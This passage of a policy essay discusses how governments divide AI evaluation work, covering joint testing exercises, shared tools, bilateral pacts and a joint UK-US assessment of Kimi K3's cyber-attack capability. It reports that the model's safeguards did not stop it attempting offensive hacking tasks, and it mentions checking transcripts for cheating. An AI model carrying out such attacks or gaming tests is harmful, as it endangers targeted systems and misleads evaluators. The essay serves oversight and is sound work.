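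The joint testing exercises do not seem to have continued. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no published exercise after July 2025. Their review of the exercise reports also found that the institutes that led an exercise ran the models too, while others often translated prompts or marked answers. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. The United States did not take part in the exercise on agents, although the testers used its version of one set of puzzles.

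This division of labour makes the exercises a weaker check. A Kenyan expert who marks answers in Kiswahili can catch a bad translation or an unreliable judge, but is unlikely to find a mistake in how Singapore ran the model. A report with nine institutes' names on it may contain only one or two independent measurements.

### What governments already share

Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, is the tool that institutes share most widely. It sends tasks to a model, gives the model tools, scores the answers and keeps the logs. AISI released it in spring 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes now use it, and it could become the industry standard. A new institute that uses Inspect can start testing within weeks, and other teams can read its logs.

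The drawback is that a fault in Inspect could give all its users wrong results at once. Singapore maintains a separate program, Moonshot, and the 2024 pilot used both. Keeping two programs may duplicate some work, but it is a cheap way to make institutes less likely to share the same errors, at least if they run important tests on both.

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have also tested a Chinese model together. Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's program of a similar name) released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two bodies published a joint assessment a week later, before the company had published the model's weights.

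One part of the assessment used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

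These results help track the gap between open and closed models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same range with the same token limit, so on this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

The report carries two governments' names but gives a single set of results and does not explain who ran which tests. The institutes may have split the work to finish within a week, which would have been sensible for a quick first look. Readers should treat the report as one assessment rather than assume that one government checked the other's work. AISI planned further tests of its own once the weights were public.

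Alongside the Network, governments have signed a growing number of bilateral agreements. In May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed to share information on what frontier models can do, do joint research and allow staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The staff exchanges may be the most valuable part, because someone who has worked at AISI for six months will know which of its results to trust.

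Britain's agreement with Germany in June is more cautious. In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the German digital minister said the cooperation respects the powers of the EU's AI Office. Germany can share its own expertise, but presumably can't pass on what the AI Office learns by using its legal powers. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that Germany reached a similar understanding with France in July. Each agreement is reasonable, but meetings for several overlapping ones could take up a good deal of a small institute's time.

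The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a common starting point for understanding AI trends. AISI coordinated its interim version in May 2024. The report reviews the evidence on AI progress and risks and sets out where experts disagree, so a government with no forecasters of its own can start from the same facts as Britain. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which the OECD published on its AI policy website, cites the report as an authority. But full editions come out about a year apart, so ministers also need more recent information.

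### Ways to divide the rest

The obvious way to divide testing is by access. Britain and America would test closed models before release, while other institutes would study open-weight models and repeat tests on closed ones after release. This is close to what happens now. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work on Mythos, and that Britain would cooperate with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

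The objection is that everyone else would depend on two governments, one of which can interrupt the other's access, as it did that September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see AISI as a possible "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That may reassure countries that distrust both the United States and China, but AISI's early results still depend on American companies.

Dividing the work by language makes sense, since a Korean institute will test Korean better than a British one. But Adan and colleagues warn that the countries supplying the languages can have little control over the test. In the exercise on agents, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice this had the least say over the judges. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.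 This would also make the results more reliable, because more institutes would run the models themselves.

Institutes could also specialise by danger, as they did when Britain led on hacking and Singapore on fraud. A team that spends years on one subject should become very good at it. But other governments may lack the knowledge to spot its mistakes, and one that relies on an ally for biological risks may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the questions used to reach it. The Canadian institute has argued for openness about methods, except for dangerous data and details of jailbreaks.

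Wider sharing makes a leak more likely, and a leaked test soon becomes useless because a developer might train a model on the questions, even by accident. If each institute holding a secret test had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, ten holders would have about an 18% chance of at least one leak. Two or three holders would be enough to provide a check at much less risk.

If governments divided testing by country, each would test its own companies' models. South Korea has done this with Kanana Essence 1.5, from the Korean company Kakao. MLex (2025) reports that the model got higher safety scores than models from Meta and Mistral on the government's own tools. The result may well be right, but a government that wants its national AI industry to succeed has an interest in finding that its models are safer. When it tests a rival's model, it has an interest in finding the opposite, as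 the American commerce secretary's remarks about DeepSeek showed. In both cases, a second test by a country with less at stake would be worthwhile.

### An answer for each task

No single rule fits all of this work. The table gives the arrangement that the evidence best supports for each task.

| Task | Arrangement | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Building an expensive test | Divide | One or two builders for each danger, who lend the test to a few others |
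| Testing a model before release | Divide | One or two institutes with access, with another checking their transcripts |
| Testing an important model after release | Repeat | At least one more team, with different software and prompts |
| Writing standards for tests | Share | The International Network |
| Collecting trend data | Share | Every institute that runs tests |
| Interpreting trends | Repeat | Several governments and outside groups, separately |
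| Secret work on threats | Mostly keep national | Intelligence agencies, which share findings with close allies |
| Warning ministers | Repeat | Each government for itself |

Institutes can share test transcripts when early access to models is scarce. If AISI has a week with an unreleased model, the developer is unlikely to give another institute a week too, but it might let AISI send the transcripts to a trusted ally. The ally's staff could check them for cheating, faulty scoring or an unintended way into the network. They could not find out what the model would have done with better prompts, so someone should still repeat the test after release.

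Trend data are harder to combine because institutes use different tasks. In the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI and CAISI addressed this by estimating each model's ability on a common scale from its results on several sets of tasks. This allows models to be compared even if they were not all tested on the same tasks. A 400-point rise multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. Kimi K3's position was less certain because it was based only on the 41 browser flaws.

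Once the data are public, several teams should draw their own trend lines. Agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they use different tasks, as AISI and METR do.

Secret work is the least suitable for the Network. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already exchange intelligence with New Zealand through the Five Eyes partnership, but the Network's other members do not belong to it. Sharing secrets can also make weak evidence look strong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on the false story of one informant, whom German intelligence had interviewed. Allies who exchange conclusions about another country's AI programme need to say enough about where the evidence came from to show whether they are relying on the same source.

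Each government has to write its own warnings, because the same model can pose different risks to different countries. An Australian minister needs to know the risk to Australian hospitals, and will have to answer to Australian voters for ignoring a warning. Governments can still compare their warnings afterwards and ask why they differ.

### The Manchester Compact and Britain's offer

Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would add a political agreement to this technical work. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

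Incident reports are the easiest of these to share, and the benefit would be immediate. In Australia's Medicare breach, an AI agent entered government systems. A common rule could set a deadline for telling the affected government in such cases. Independent checks of frontier models are harder to share because most G20 countries have nobody who could carry them out.

The G20 also has different members from the Network. It includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, whose participation would benefit an agreement on AI, but not Singapore, which has run much of the joint testing. It would make sense for the G20 to agree on what developers owe governments and for the Network to work out how to test whether developers meet those obligations. AISI's proposed standards are due before the Miami meeting in mid-December. They could build on the Network's guide but would have to go well beyond it, because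 a promise that people can step in when AI goes wrong means little without agreed tests of agents and of whether they accept correction.

Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise to other countries could help fill the gap, but AISI sees unreleased models by agreement with their developers and presumably can't show them to a third country without permission. AISI's roughly 100 technical staff also can't test models for the whole G20 while keeping up with their own work.

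AISI would also do better to help other governments run their own tests than to send them its reports, because twenty governments that rely on the same report still have only one test between them. If Brazil wanted to know whether a new model threatens its banks, for example, AISI could lend it a cyber range and an engineer for a month. Brazilian staff could then run the model with prompts in Portuguese and software that their own banks use. This would cost Britain more than sending a report, but the Brazilians might find a mistake in AISI's work, just as the pilot exposed one in Singapore's.
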